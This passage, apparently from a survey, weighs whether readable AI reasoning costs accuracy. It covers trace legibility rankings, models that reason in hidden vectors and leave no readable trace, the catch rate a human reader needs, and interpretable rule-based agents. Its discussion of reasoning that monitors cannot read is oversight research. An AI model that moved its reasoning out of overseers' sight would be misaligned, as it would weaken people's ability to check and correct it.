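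Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, or −0.37 after controlling for trace length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 81% of the time but came 11th for transfer utility. Other models do not fit the pattern. Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy at 70%, came first for transfer utility, while Magistral-Small, at 62%, came last. The rank correlation across the 12 models is only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, so even a strong correlation would not show that higher accuracy made them less legible. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the trade-off is inevitable or arises because nobody has trained these models to be legible.

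The results show more clearly that readability requires extra computation. Traces with high transfer utility tended to be long. OpenReasoning-32B, which came second, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, and Gemma-3-12B, which came seventh, wrote 686. The extra length can help when another model has to check the work. On mathematics, traces with higher transfer utility led small monitors to raise fewer false alarms. On science questions, this benefit disappeared after the researchers controlled for length, probably because the monitors lacked the facts they needed.

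Reasoning traces that help a small model may not help a person. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third for transfer utility, but *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found its traces more mentally demanding and frustrating than summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or traces generated by a correct algorithm.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

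The fairest comparison for an agent that writes its reasoning is an agent that does a similar amount of reasoning without words. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, before it picks each word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that picking a word discards whatever else the hidden state held, such as a second plausible next step.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that feeds a model's hidden state straight back in as its next input instead of first converting it to text. The model can repeat this several times before it writes an answer, and these steps leave no trace to read. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of searching. Hao and colleagues attribute this to hidden states that keep several possible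 next steps open at once.

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares how much information a word and a hidden state can carry. A word from a vocabulary of V words carries at most log₂ V bits, and a hidden state of d numbers carries up to d × B bits if each number holds B reliable bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a word carries at most about 17 bits. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers could carry 2,048 bits, about 120 times as much, even with only one reliable bit per number.

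Models that reason in vectors have not yet turned this capacity into a comparable gain in accuracy. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) timed several methods on one question at a time. The best earlier methods kept 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning at 2.0 times the speed, or 91% at 3.9 times. The new method, FLaRe, kept 97% at 3.9 times the speed. Written reasoning is therefore still slightly more accurate, but slower. The comparison somewhat favours words, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text before learning to reason in vectors.

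In some applications, reasoning in vectors instead of words improves both accuracy and speed. *OneLatent* (2026) describes a product recommendation system that replaces its written reasoning with three special tokens that have no readable meaning. On the broadest category of product, its rate of correct recommendations rose from 0.354 to 0.401, and it handled 17.49 times as many requests per second. Written reasoning had given this system only small and inconsistent gains over answering directly, so dropping it gave up little. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports that models reasoning in hidden states can learn a search procedure that keeps working on problems deeper than those they were trained on.

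Other experiments cast doubt on how much the hidden steps contribute. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that removing them from trained Coconut models changed at most 1.0% of predictions. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) finds that Coconut can solve ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, without any reasoning steps. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), raising the number of hidden steps from 6 to 21 left Coconut's accuracy between 31% and 34% but cut its speed advantage over written reasoning from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. A hidden step can apparently contribute as little as an empty written thought, and a person is less likely to notice.

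Researchers can sometimes convert hidden reasoning steps back into words. On a set of school mathematics problems, they recovered the intermediate results this way. A designer who uses hidden vectors for speed might therefore still recover some of the reasoning, but the words would be a translation made afterwards, and someone would have to test whether it was faithful to the hidden steps.

### Is the trade-off real?

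The case for a real trade-off rests on the legibility tax, the small loss from DeepSeek's language reward and the time that written reasoning takes. Those who accept it can still argue that the price is worth paying. Suppose an unreadable agent makes e mistakes per 100 decisions and a readable one makes g more, but a person who reads the text catches a share c of them. Fewer mistakes get through with the readable agent if:

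(e + g)(1 − c) < e, or c > g / (e + g)

If the unreadable agent makes 8 mistakes and the readable one makes 10, the reader has to catch more than a fifth of the readable agent's mistakes to leave fewer than 8. This calculation leaves out the reader's time and any good decisions the reader blocks. It also assumes that nobody can catch the unreadable agent's mistakes by other means. The share of mistakes the reader catches, c, could be close to zero if the explanations make mistakes more convincing, as they did when people answered questions with a language model's help.

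In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without evidence. When the inputs are well-chosen, meaningful quantities, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. In one of Rudin's examples, a few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts. Rudin also points out that many models usually fit the same data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. People who can read a model can also find errors in its data and improve the model, which may make it more accurate.

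Rudin's argument concerns predictions more than sequences of actions, but Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, provide a test for reinforcement learning. Their agent has a list of if–then rules for each action, and every rule has a weight. The value of an action is the sum of the weights of the rules that apply:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ βᵢ φᵢ(s)

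Here φᵢ is 1 if rule i's condition holds in state s and 0 otherwise, and βᵢ is the rule's weight. In blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of stopping when the player has at least 20. Another subtracts 0.769 from the value of taking a card when the player has at least 17 and no ace that can count as 11. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so the rules fully determine its choice. To learn, it repeatedly drops the rule with the smallest weight and looks for a better one.

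Yang and colleagues gave the rule agent ten rules per action and compared it with four standard agents on seven small tasks. The table leaves out one standard agent, A2C, which never had the best score. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. The gap is the best standard agent's score minus the rule agent's.

| Task | Rules | Lookup table | DQN | PPO | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
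| Mountain Car | −147.65 | −148.99 | −147.51 | −150.4 | 0.14 |
| Cliff Walk | −13.00 | −13.00 | −13.00 | −101.31 | 0 |
| Taxi | −21.49 | 10.60 | 3.27 | −64.14 | 32.09 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0 |
| Postman, 4×4 grid | 34.25 | 34.83 | 22.95 | 24.52 | 0.58 |
| Postman, 5×5 grid | 32.51 | 35.75 | 33.84 | −58.11 | 3.24 |
| Postman, 7×7 grid | 28.60 | 28.23 | 27.26 | −91.58 | −0.37 |

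On five of the seven tasks the gap is close to zero, which supports Rudin's view. Yang and colleagues also report that the rules match or beat PPO, but this is weak evidence for the rules because PPO clearly failed to learn some of the tasks. In Cliff Walk, PPO averaged −101, while every other agent in the table found the shortest safe path, which scores −13.

In Mountain Car, the agent earned more reward with ten rules per action than with five, twenty or fifty. Yang and colleagues think five were too few to describe the task and the larger sets fit accidental patterns in the training data. The agent with fifty rules per action reached the goal most often but wasted more moves. Up to a point, then, a shorter and more readable list also led to a better policy.

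The exception is Taxi, where the agent has to collect a passenger and deliver them to one of several places. The right move depends on the combination of all these locations, and Yang and colleagues concede that a fixed number of rules could not capture a good strategy. They describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and precision.

The survey by Saulières describes some readable agents that perform as well as less readable ones and others that perform worse. An algorithm called VIPER produces decision trees that perform as well as the networks they imitate. In the video game *Pong*, the tree also makes it possible to look for a mathematical proof that the agent never loses, which would be very hard with a network. In a racing simulator, however, groups of many trees drove better than a single tree but were harder to interpret.

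These successes carry over only to tasks with similar inputs. The seven tasks describe each state with a few numbers that a person can understand, such as the car's speed or the dealer's card, and Rudin's claim is strongest for inputs of this kind. An agent that sees camera images or reads email would first need a system to extract readable facts, and that system's errors would widen the performance gap. With ten rules for each of its six actions, Taxi has sixty, which is a lot for a person to add up at every step, and a set large enough to close the gap would be even harder to read.
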